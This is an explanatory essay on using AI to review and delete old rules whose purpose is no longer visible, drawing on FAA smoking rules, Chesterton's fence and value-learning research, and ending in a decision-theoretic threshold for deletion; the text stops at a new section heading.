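# AI and the Mass Deletion of Rules Whose Purpose Is No Longer Visible

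## Rules, their purposes and how a purpose is lost

Governments, companies and other organisations find it easier to add rules than to remove them. Here, a rule is any standing constraint on action: a statute, a regulation, a company procedure, a check built into software, or a restriction on what an AI system may do. Organisations occasionally try to clear out old rules, and since 2025 some governments have used AI to do this because a language model can read an entire legal code. Mass deletion is the removal of many rules in one exercise, by a common test, with little time for each. Some old rules no longer do anything, while others still protect someone even though the people applying them could not say how. Mass deletion is difficult because the two kinds can look alike on paper.

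### Two relics of smoking on aircraft

Practically all scheduled airlines have banned smoking since 2000, but US regulations still require ashtrays on airliners. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, one paragraph forbids smoking in aircraft lavatories and the next requires ashtrays on or near the entry side of the lavatory doors, whether or not smoking is allowed elsewhere on board. A reviewer with only five minutes would probably delete the second paragraph.

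The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, explains the ashtrays in another document, *Airplane Cabin Fire Protection* (1991). It traces them to a directive the agency issued in April 1974, after a fire broke out in a lavatory area during a flight. The document does not name the flight, but it was probably a Varig jet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed in 1973, killing 123 people. Afar's *Why Do Airplanes Still Have Ashtrays?* gives the popular account that a cigarette in the lavatory started the fire. Someone who smokes despite the ban needs a place to put the cigarette other than a bin full of paper towels. People still break the ban, and a Cathay Pacific attendant told Time that she catches a smoker about every six months.

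Smoke detectors raise the question of whether the ashtray is still needed. The FAA faced a similar question in 1991 about the waste bins, which already had to contain a fire. After two cabin fires in 1983, one of which killed 23 people, inspectors found that ordinary wear had weakened the bins. The agency added detectors and automatic extinguishers but kept the containment requirement, reasoning that even a worn bin slows a fire. A reviewer looking for duplicate rules could easily mistake this deliberate overlap for clutter.

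Until October 2024, a neighbouring FAA rule required that crews be able to switch off the "No Smoking" sign. The agency said in the Federal Register (2024) that it had spent almost 30 years granting exemptions and other workarounds to manufacturers and airlines that wanted the sign permanently lit. Part of the problem dated from 1990, when the FAA consolidated its sign requirements and so extended the switch requirement to aircraft on which smoking was not allowed. Those aircraft had previously needed only a placard. In February 2024 United Airlines briefly could not fly a handful of new Airbus planes because their signs would not turn off, as the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter noted in *FAA* (2024). When the FAA changed the rule, it made the switch optional instead of forbidding it, because some private flights still allow smoking.

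A search for leftovers from the smoking era would return both rules. A reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing three things that aren't in the text: what harm each rule addressed, whether people still do the thing that causes it, and what else would prevent it if the rule were deleted.

### Why a rule and its purpose come apart

A rule's purpose is the benefit it provides, or that its makers meant it to provide, as distinct from what its text commands. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer called this the rule's background justification. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991), which summarises his book *Playing by the Rules*, treats a rule as a generalisation from its justification. For example, lawmakers want only responsible people to drive, but responsibility is hard to test, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. The age limit is over-inclusive because it keeps some responsible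 fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule shuts out a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear.

For Schauer, a rule differs from a rule of thumb in that people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. He calls such a generalisation "entrenched". A waiter who turns away every dog is applying a rule, while one who considers whether each dog will bother the diners is using the sign as a reminder of its purpose. One reason to prefer the first waiter is that people who judge every case afresh also make mistakes. The book presents the choice as a trade-off between those mistakes and the cases where the rule doesn't serve its purpose. In her review of the book, DeCew observes that, on this view, over- and under-inclusive rules are not defective and only raise the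 question of whether to keep or revise them.

A silly result is therefore poor evidence that a rule is obsolete, since nearly every rule produces some. Schauer also points out that a justification usually serves a deeper one, and a reviewer's verdict can depend on the level at which they stop. The smoking ban made the ashtray obsolete if its purpose is to give smokers somewhere to tap their ash, but not if its purpose is to keep burning cigarettes out of the bin.

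### How a purpose drops out of sight

People can obey an entrenched rule for decades without consulting its purpose, so following it does little to help them remember the purpose. An engineer adds a step to a checklist after an accident, and when she retires, her successors learn the step but not about the accident. Records go missing, or are kept where someone reading the rule has no reason to look. The ashtray regulation, for example, does not mention the fire that prompted it; the explanation is in a notice about smoke detectors and extinguishers.

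A rule's purpose can also be hard to see because the rule works. If a house has good locks and no burglaries, the locks can come to seem unnecessary. Similarly, an airline that has had no lavatory fires cannot tell from that fact alone whether its precautions prevented them or the danger has passed.

Sometimes a rule gains a second function. The FAA's *Compartment interiors* (1965) required ashtrays only in compartments where smoking was allowed. The 1974 directive put them by the lavatory doors, when passengers could still smoke in their seats, and today they are there for passengers who smoke illegally. An official who found the 1965 text would learn why aircraft had ashtrays but would draw the wrong conclusion about the ones by the lavatories. Some rule-makers never state a reason at all, perhaps because a coalition could agree on a law's wording but not on its purpose.

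A hidden purpose is a benefit that a rule still provides but that nobody can find in its text or accessible record. The ashtray is an easy case, because an hour in the archives is enough to find its purpose. Unplanned second functions and unstated reasons are harder, because even a complete archive might not contain them.

### How a purpose really ends

An obsolete rule is one that no longer provides any benefit, even if it once did. There are a great many of them. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how legal codes fill up with provisions that no longer perform their intended legal function, and identifies five causes. Whether a provision still performs that function is close to, but not the same as, whether anyone still benefits from it, so the last column below is inferred from the paper's examples.

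| Cause | Example | Has the benefit ended? |
|---|---|---|
| A higher law supersedes the provision | San Francisco's code still provides for a redevelopment agency, though California abolished such agencies in 2012 | Yes |
| A court invalidates it | New York law still calls for reports on action against "subversive" teachers, under a scheme the Supreme Court struck down in 1967 | Yes, while the ruling stands |
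| Rules accrete | One California statute favours environmental protection and another favours housing, and builders must satisfy both | Often not |
| Officials neglect it | San Francisco bakeries that deliver bread must keep a pine box with two coats of paint | Unclear |
| Practice changes | San Francisco regulates vaudeville houses | Almost certainly |

Accretion differs from the others. The two California statutes obstruct each other because both still have force and beneficiaries, so the remedy is to reconcile them. Deleting either would be a policy choice. Neglect is also ambiguous, since officials may ignore a rule because the harm has gone, because everybody complies, or because they have no money to enforce it. Even a court ruling can be reversed. Ho and colleagues note that laws can then become enforceable again without a new vote, as happened after *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court's 2022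 decision on abortion.

Rules can stay in force after they have lost their purpose. The US Treasury stopped minting presidential $1 coins for circulation in 2011, and the coin programme ended in 2016. The Federal Reserve must still send Congress an annual report on the programme, and for over a decade it has used the report to recommend ending the requirement. Ho and colleagues argue that such rules survive because legislators win credit for new laws but almost none for maintaining old ones, and because no institution has the job of looking for provisions that have stopped working. The survival of a rule is therefore weak evidence that anyone still wants it. This complicates value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, their instructions and the state in which they left the world.

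### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for caution comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton in *The Thing* (1929), a collection of essays that he wrote for Catholic publications, according to The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57*. In an essay defending the family household against its critics, he describes a reformer who comes upon a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses and tells him to come back when he does see its use, and then he may be allowed to destroy it.

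1. Fences do not grow. Somebody built this one, and the builder was probably neither asleep nor mad.
2. The builder therefore had "some reason for thinking it would be a good thing for somebody".
3. Until we know the reason, we cannot judge whether it was a good one.
4. When something that people like ourselves set up looks entirely meaningless, we have very probably overlooked something.
5. So nobody should destroy an institution before learning how it arose and what it was for.

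Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should remove a rule before being able to say why it was made. Someone who knows the reason is free to decide that the purpose was bad, has since become bad, or is no longer served. Chesterton thought Joan of Arc was the person most entitled not to wear a skirt, because she knew why women wore them.

The second premise claims very little, since "somebody" need not be the public and the reason need not be a good one. The fourth is a claim about how often puzzling rules turn out to be useful, and Chesterton offers no count. The third seems too strong, since one can learn a good deal about a rule from its effects without knowing its history. For example, a city could suspend a parking rule for a year and watch what happens. That method works badly for rules against rare disasters, though, because a year without ashtrays would most likely pass without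 a fire.

One objection to Chesterton's principle is that it favours the status quo. The person who wants change must do all the work, and because reasons are often lost, a rule could become permanent merely because nobody kept a record of its purpose. Modern societies have also discarded many inherited restrictions, mostly with good results. The reply is that Chesterton asks reformers only to understand a rule before they decide whether to remove it. Many of the successful reforms met that condition. Britain widened the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928, and both sides argued throughout about what the restrictions were for. But this reply doesn't help when nobody can recover the reason. Chesterton tells the reformer to "go away and think" but sets no time limit, and he offers no further guidance to a reviewer who has thought and found nothing.

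Other critics doubt that there was ever a good reason to find. Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in December 2022, uses public choice theory, the economic analysis of political behaviour, to argue that lobbyists secured most economic regulation for their own protection. He argues that this work satisfies Chesterton's fence, because economists have explained why the regulations were introduced. As evidence of their effects, he quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who said that almost all the studies of regulation he published as a journal editor had found bad results.

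This is a correct reading of Chesterton, because finding a lobbyist's reason for a rule satisfies his test. It is a weaker argument for mass deletion. A theory of why most rules exist does not establish why a particular rule exists, and Corcoran's own sources make exceptions. Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution, whom he cites, thinks environmental protections have probably done more good than harm. A rule introduced for a bad reason may also have since come to serve a good purpose. Lobbyists can secure repeals too, and Corcoran concedes in the discussion below his essay that much of what politicians advertise as deregulation substitutes new rules that suit special interests.

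For a large legal code, the strongest objection is cost, because finding the reason for a rule can cost more than the rule itself. When California reorganised its trial courts, it asked its Law Revision Commission to identify the statutes that the change had made obsolete, and gave it until January 2002. The commission delivered the first part of its recommendations in March 2002 and the ninth in August 2022. That search concerned the effects of a single known reform. Recovering the original reason for every provision would be a larger task, and some provisions are too trivial to justify paying a historian to explain them.

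It makes sense to scale the search for a rule's purpose to the harm that deleting the rule could cause. A quick check is enough if the worst result of deleting a report is that somebody asks for it back, but not if the deletion could lead to a fire in flight. This amends Chesterton's principle, which made no exception for trivial fences. It also requires people to estimate the possible harm before they know what the rule is for, and that estimate may be badly wrong when the purpose is hidden.

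### Two errors, and what AI changes

A reviewer can err by removing a rule that still served a purpose worth its burden (wrongful deletion) or by keeping one that is obsolete or more burdensome than it is worth (wrongful retention). Striking the ashtray rule would probably be a wrongful deletion, and the three decades of exemptions for the sign switch are an example of wrongful retention. Keeping a rule can take a lot of staff time. Ho and colleagues mention a report on the Social Security Administration's printing operations that occupied 95 employees for four months.

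However, a rule's burden alone does not show whether it has lost its purpose. The rule requiring ashtrays in aircraft lavatories still has one, but Fear of Landing's *Why do aircraft still have ashtrays in the lavatory?* recounts how an airline flew an empty plane from Toronto to Halifax to replace a missing ashtray, so that its passengers left nine hours late. Keeping a useless rule is also easier to notice than deleting a useful one. The people who fill in a useless form know about it every year, whereas the victims of a wrongful deletion may not appear for a long time and may never learn that a rule once protected them.

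With a fixed amount of information, a stricter test for removing rules means that fewer are wrongly deleted but more are wrongly kept. AI could reduce this tradeoff by making information easier to gather. The US Code runs to about 33 million words, which would take one person roughly a year to read full-time. Analyzing it is harder. In the 1980s the Justice Department spent two years trying to count the federal crimes and gave up. Software can now do such surveys routinely, as a Stanford team did with San Francisco's reporting requirements.

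AI can review rules with so little labor that one test can be applied to all of them. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, previewed a proposal to scan about 200,000 federal rules with an AI tool and flag half of them for elimination. A month later it unveiled a system to identify regulatory text that no statute requires. But a rule can serve a purpose even if no statute requires it. An ashtray in an aircraft lavatory is useful if passengers still smoke, whether or not a statute requires it. Human reviewers make different mistakes, and colleagues catch some of them, but a single flawed test repeats the same mistake in every field where it is used.

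Checking 100,000 flagged rules at one hour each would take fifty people a full year. An agency that wants results sooner has to spend only minutes on each rule or rely on the model's summary. A model with access to old notices might well find the 1974 fire. But if a rule's purpose is not in the record, the search will find nothing, just as it would for a rule that no longer serves a purpose.

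## What the existence of a rule tells a learner

A reviewer who can't find a rule's purpose still knows that somebody made the rule and that others have kept it. Value learning treats such facts as evidence of what people want. A learner compares explanations by how likely each one makes what it observes. The two basic explanations for an old rule are that it still serves a purpose, or that it has outlived its purpose and nobody has removed it. The rule's existence favours the first explanation only if useless rules tend to disappear.

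Researchers have formalised this kind of inference mainly for robots and simulated agents in small artificial worlds, and only part of their reasoning applies to a legal code.

### The vase that Alice did not break

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) begins with an example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the shortest path. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does care.

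An AIhub article on the research gives the similar example of a house of cards, which nobody would have taken the trouble to build unless they cared about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a pristine carpet next to a paved path. A robot that has never seen anyone cross the room can still work out that people have been avoiding the carpet.

Shah and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP):

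1. Describe the room by features, such as the number of broken vases, and represent Alice's preferences as a set of weights on those features, θ.
2. Assume that Alice usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others, and picks almost at random when there is little between them.
3. For a given θ, consider every sequence of T steps that could have led to the room's present state, s₀, and add up their probabilities. The total is p(s₀ | θ), the probability that someone with those preferences would have left the room like this.
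4. Adjust θ to make that probability as high as possible, while also giving some weight to a prior guess about θ.
5. Combine the result with the instruction Alice gave: θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the instruction counts.

The researchers compared RLSP with three simpler policies in five simulated environments, one of which had an easy and a hard version.

| Environment | Obey the instruction literally | Penalise any change | Penalise closing off options | RLSP |
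|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train running on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no instruction given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction covers this | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the instruction omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
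| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Refusing all change did badly in several of these tests. In one, the robot broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. In the battery tests, the cautious policies treated using a battery as damage. Because one battery was gone and the train was still running, RLSP inferred that Alice wanted it to run. A reviewer who never changed an old rule would make the same mistake as the cautious robots whenever a rule had to change to keep serving its purpose.

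RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had no chance to break it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. Oddly, the robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then ran past the vase.

RLSP also needs a list of relevant features and a complete model of how the room changes, both of which the researchers supplied. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-made features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards. From a single snapshot, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator. Neither paper tested its method on anything like an institution, where the "state" includes thousands of documents and the people who shaped it are mostly gone.

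### From a vase to an inherited rule

Suppose the vase is a rule and Alice is a succession of officials, any of whom could have repealed it. Suppose they never repeal a useful rule and repeal 10% of the remaining useless ones each year. After twenty years, only 12% of the useless rules are left. A reviewer who initially thought a rule equally likely to be useful or useless should now be 89% confident that a surviving rule is useful. If officials instead repeal 0.5% of the useless rules each year, 90% of them survive, and the reviewer's confidence rises only to about 53%. These rates are invented, but they show that a reviewer can infer little from a rule's age without some idea of how often officials repeal useless rules.

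Shah and colleagues found that RLSP still tended to infer correctly what the robot should not do when they overstated how long Alice had been in the room. The longer a vase survives in a busy room, the stronger the evidence that somebody cares about it. Many legal provisions are more like the vase far from Alice's route. No official has ever had a reason to look at them, so their survival is weaker evidence that anybody cares about them.

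The inference is also weaker for rules than for vases, because a vase in a busy room gets broken unless people take care, while a rule stays in force until someone repeals it. The requirement for a report on presidential $1 coins has lasted this way. Making a rule usually takes effort, so its existence is fairly good evidence that somebody once wanted it, but much weaker evidence that anyone wants it now.

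Better evidence comes from occasions when officials considered the rule and went to some trouble to keep it, perhaps by amending it, spending money on enforcement or refusing a request for an exemption. The FAA, for example, decided in 1991 to keep fire-resistant waste bins after adding smoke detectors, when it had an obvious opportunity to drop the older requirement.

Lobbying can produce the same signs of care. A trade association that defends a licensing rule every year may leave much the same record of amendments and hearings as a safety inspectorate defending a fire rule. The learner would be right to infer that somebody values the licensing rule, but that somebody may be the firms it shields from competition. RLSP attributes the state of the room to a single person, and Shah and colleagues leave the case of several people with different goals to future work. To find out whether the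 public benefits, the learner needs to know who gains from the rule and who loses.

The method can also miss things that people value highly. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer the preference. It can similarly miss a rule's unplanned second function, because nobody passed or defended the rule for that function and so there is no effort for the learner to notice.

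Learning from inherited rules may also help to preserve obsolete ones. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that an AI system trained on examples of accepted behaviour, such as children's stories, may learn and perpetuate norms that people have since abandoned. Automated review could make this worse. If a system keeps a rule because earlier officials kept it, the rule will have survived even longer by the next review, although nobody has considered its merits in the meantime.

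### The text as a clue to what its makers meant

A rule's wording is evidence too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies the written objective that a designer gives a robot. In its example, Alice wants a robot to cross open ground to a target, so she gives it a scoring formula that rewards short routes and discourages driving on grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so if the robot later comes across lava, the formula gives the lava an arbitrary score and the robot may drive into it.

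The paper's proposal is that the robot should treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she was thinking about. It assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that work well, by the standard of their true aims, in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true objective, given the one that Alice wrote down. Because her test ground had no lava, an objective that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignored it. The robot can therefore tell roughly how Alice values grass, but not how she values lava. It plans for the worst case among the objectives that remain plausible, so it drives around the lava.

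In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that reasoned in this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the formula literally, even when they had no category for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when the formula relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The robots that reasoned about Alice's aims had a harder time inferring them from squares that the classifier had already labelled.

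This is close to Schauer's account of a rule as a generalisation from its justification, with the drafter in the role of the designer. In 1965, the FAA would have required ashtrays wherever people could smoke whether it wanted to keep cabins tidy or prevent fires, so a reader cannot tell from the text which purpose the agency had in mind.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) treats many rules as stored results of agreements that people would reach if they had time to bargain. It suggests that when circumstances change, an AI system can go back to the reasoning behind the agreement. For example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer apply once the emergency is over. This is easy to work out because everyone can tell what the sign was for. A system that does not know what the parties to an agreement cared about cannot work out what they would agree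 to today.

An instruction to delete rules is itself a stated objective. Someone who tells an AI system to flag every rule that no statute requires is probably thinking of clutter. If the system finds a safety rule that an agency adopted at its own discretion, it is in the same position as the robot at the edge of the lava, because the instruction covers a case its author may never have considered. On this reasoning, the system should ask before recommending deletion.

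Asking is better than always assuming the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and would drive around a giant pot of gold. An AI that reviewed rules this way would wrongly keep them on a large scale. Their model also treats a designer's mistakes as random and leaves systematic ones to future work. Legislators' mistakes are often systematic, for instance when only one side of an industry helps with the drafting.

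### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Some rules exist only as habits. Staff at a plant might never open two particular valves together, and new colleagues copy them without asking why. An AI system that rewrote the plant's procedures from the manual could remove this precaution without anyone noticing.

Constraint inference is meant to recover such limits from an expert's behaviour when the expert's goal is already known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts it with inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer the goal itself.

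Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first predict what people would do without constraints, then look for behaviour they predicted that never occurs. Their algorithm selects the constraint that rules out the most predicted behaviour without ruling out anything people actually did. It adds further constraints one at a time and stops when another would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour. Without a stopping rule like this, the best explanation would always be that everything people did not do was forbidden.

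They tested this on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, using 100 sample journeys from one corner to another. The constraints the algorithm inferred were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the other direction, so that move would have been rare even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. From the paths alone, the algorithm inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

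The missed ban shows why compliance is hard to interpret. If nobody breaks a rule, it may be restraining everyone or nobody, and a learner can tell which only if it knows what people would do without the rule. Scobee and Sastry had that information for the volunteers because they had also recorded people crossing the empty floor. For a regulation, the nearest equivalent would be how people behave in a place or period without that regulation. The method also requires that nobody in the sample breaks the constraint, which would be true of few real rules.

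A learner can infer a constraint correctly and still not know the reason for it. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because of its engine. Both appear in the data only as things the car does not do.

Another difficulty is that an inferred constraint covers more than the failures themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that it also includes the situations from which a failure can no longer be avoided. If a learner watches a driver steer through a forest without hitting a tree, the constraint it infers includes both collisions and situations in which the car is heading for a tree too fast to stop. Researchers had commonly assumed that the learner would recover only the collisions.

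Many safety rules forbid situations of this second kind. A missing ashtray does no harm in itself, so a reviewer who looks for harm in the forbidden situation will not find any. The size of the larger set also depends on the equipment. Better brakes let a driver get closer to the trees safely, so a new technology can leave a rule stricter than necessary without making it obsolete.

Much of the recent work tries to learn constraints from less data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and has the learner choose which ones to request. It tests this approach on a simulated unicycle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses learning without examples of unsafe behaviour, which are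 usually unavailable for rules against rare disasters. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends constraint inference to more than one objective. All of this work concerns physical or simulated control tasks, whose goals are much easier to specify than those of a government agency.

### Rules with no direct benefit

In many societies that depend on maize, people soak it in an alkaline solution before eating it. Those who skip this step suffer in the long run, but those who follow it often do not know why it matters. The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, smoke the feathers of their arrows over a grill, though ethnographers think this does nothing for the arrow. An outsider watching both groups would see people putting effort into a customary step they could not justify in practical terms.

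Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, use the Awá to introduce silly rules. A rule is important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it does not. The name is not a judgement on the people who follow such rules. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and on nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is an outcast whom the others mock. An AI system that learned arrow-making by copying only the useful steps would break the group's rules.

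The paper uses a simulation to study why groups keep such rules. Each group has 100 members, some of whom punish rule-breakers. Members meet in pairs, and an outsider then obeys a rule only if the member looking on is a punisher. If the rule is important, the other member gains a point when the outsider obeys and loses one when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the outsider's choice doesn't affect anyone's score. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the share of punishers, but they learn about it from each meeting and can leave. Silly rules add meetings without replacing those with important rules, and punishers lose a small amount at every meeting by showing that they are willing to punish.

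The researchers ran 1,000 groups in each setting and varied the proportion of silly rules:

- When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of this, silly rules did harm. Groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often, because members paid the costs and learned nothing useful.
- When 60% were punishers but members had lost confidence in that figure, cheap silly rules helped. About three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of meetings involved silly rules survived 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were rarer, the surviving groups lost most of their members before they stabilised.
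- When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. This was the better outcome, because membership had become a bad deal.

In this model, a silly rule gives people an easy way to find out whether their neighbours would enforce the rules that matter. The rule has a hidden purpose, so it is not obsolete.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) reports a different benefit. In its simulated world, learning agents ate berries worth four points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry became worth only one point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and could not tell which had poisoned it.

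In some versions of this world, the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate it, the others saw that agent change colour and could zap it with a beam. The attacker then earned 15 points and the target lost 35. An agent that zapped an innocent one lost 20 points. Another version also made a harmless berry taboo. The researchers trained 15 populations of 12 agents under each set of taboos.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo against eating it, because punishment came soon after the mistake. When the researchers added a second, pointless taboo, the agents learned to avoid the poison faster, and for a while the group earned more in total, even counting the losses from the extra punishment. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found this advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth was not significant after correction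 for multiple comparisons. They attribute the advantage to practice at punishing. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so a second taboo gave the agents more opportunities to learn it. Once punishment was reliable, the agents learned more quickly what to avoid.

The advantage was temporary. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier version of the study, suggests that this may be due to the burden of maintaining a rule with no material function. It says such burdens weigh strongly against the usefulness of silly rules in the real world. It also notes that the experimenters supplied the taboos, so the study does not show how a group would come to adopt one.

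These results would justify keeping few of the rules in a legal code, because both mechanisms depend on people seeing others obey or break a rule and responding to it. That happens with a dress code or a queueing convention, but not with a requirement to file a report that nobody reads. Where the mechanisms do apply, the benefit comes from having many such rules, so removing any one of them would make almost no difference. A reviewer who tested them one at a time could correctly find each of them dispensable, remove them all, and lose the benefit.

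Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield also argue that an AI system needs to distinguish important rules from silly ones. Otherwise, when following every rule becomes too burdensome, it will cut back on all of them equally instead of giving up the silly ones first. They suggest that important rules should differ between groups only for a reason, whereas silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A rule that many jurisdictions adopted independently is therefore more likely to matter. This guide is imperfect, because governments copy each other's laws and a rule found in only one place may address a local danger. Silly rules are also used to test language models. *Reading the Room* (2026) constructs 48 norms that a model is unlikely to have met in training, so that following them is a sign of learning.

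### How much an empty search shows

Before searching for a rule's purpose, a reviewer can use evidence of this kind to estimate the chance that the rule still has one. Suppose the estimate is 60%, and the reviewer then has an AI system search the archives, which finds nothing. How far the estimate should fall depends on how often such a search finds a purpose when one exists.

Imagine 1,000 such rules, of which 600 have a live purpose and 400 are obsolete.

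| | Search that finds 70% of live purposes | Search that finds 95% of live purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Live purposes found | 420 | 570 |
| Live purposes missed | 180 | 30 |
| Obsolete rules, with nothing to find | 400 | 400 |
| Total empty searches | 580 | 430 |
| Share of empty searches where the rule has a live purpose | 31% | 7% |

The general formula, for a prior chance p and a search that finds a share d of live purposes, is:

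P(live purpose | empty search) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Both searches end in the same report, "no purpose found", but the rule has a purpose anyway in nearly one case in three after the weaker search and about one in fourteen (7%) after the stronger one. The more thorough the search, the better evidence its failure is that a rule has no purpose. Whether even 7% is low enough to justify deletion depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

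The calculation assumes that the search never invents a purpose, but a language model can usually generate a plausible reason for almost anything. If the weaker search also produced a convincing but false purpose for one in five obsolete rules, it would find nothing for only 320 of them, and a rule with no reported purpose would have a 36% chance of a live purpose instead of 31%. Of the 500 rules with a reported purpose, 80 would be obsolete.

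Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. If two independent searches would each find 70% of live purposes and both find nothing, the chance that the rule has a live purpose falls to 12%. Running the same model over the same archive twice is far from independent, because both runs will miss any document the archive lacks. Phoning a retired inspector might add more than a second run.

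The reviewer also has to find out how thorough the search is. One way is to test it on rules whose purpose officials already know and count how many it gets right. This will probably overstate how thorough the search is, since purposes that officials remember are more likely to be written down somewhere. An average can also hide large differences between fields. In a trade where people passed on their reasons by word of mouth, the same search might find only 10% of live purposes, and an empty result would then lower the chance that a rule has a live purpose only from 60% to 57%.

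## When deletion is worth the risk, for one rule and for thousands

After a thorough search finds no purpose for a rule, there may still be a 7% chance that it serves one. Whether a reviewer should delete it depends on the benefit of removing a useless rule and the harm of removing one that is still needed.

### The threshold for one rule

Let p be the chance that the rule has a live purpose. If the rule is obsolete, deleting it gains b, the burden it would otherwise have gone on imposing. If it is live, deleting it loses L, the harm that follows minus the burden saved. Deletion is worthwhile on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

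(1 − p)b > pL, or equivalently p < b / (b + L)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is $1 million and L is $200 million. The threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. At 7%, deletion has an expected gain of $0.93 million and an expected loss of about $14 million, so the reviewer should keep the rule.

A reversible trial can change the answer. Suppose the agency suspends the rule, as governments sometimes do in emergencies, and can restore it soon enough to cap the loss at $5 million. The threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, so a rule with a 7% chance of a live purpose now qualifies. A rule that has been through only the weaker search still doesn't qualify, because its chance is 31%.

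A trial caps the loss only if the harm shows up during the trial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does, and the agency makes the deletion permanent if it sees no harm. The expected loss from deleting a live rule is then about $180 million, and the threshold drops back to nearly 0.5%. Trials therefore do little to lower the risk of deleting rules against rare disasters.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss, L, to the gain, b. For a trivial report, L may be no larger than b, which puts the threshold at 50% or higher. If the chance of the loss is 7%, deletion is worth the risk as long as the loss would be less than about 13 times the gain.

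When nobody knows what a rule is for, L should be the average loss across the possibilities, which can be far higher than the most likely loss. If losing a hidden purpose would usually cost $1 million but has a one-in-twenty chance of costing $200 million, the average is about $11 million. The threshold is then about 8%, but a reviewer who considered only the usual case would set it at 50%.

The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. A deletion that saves a million firms a dollar each counts the same as one that saves a single firm a million dollars, even if the same few workers bear the risk in both cases. A rule can also still serve a purpose but cost more than it is worth. L is then negative, so deleting the rule is a gain whatever the value of p.

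### What waiting is worth

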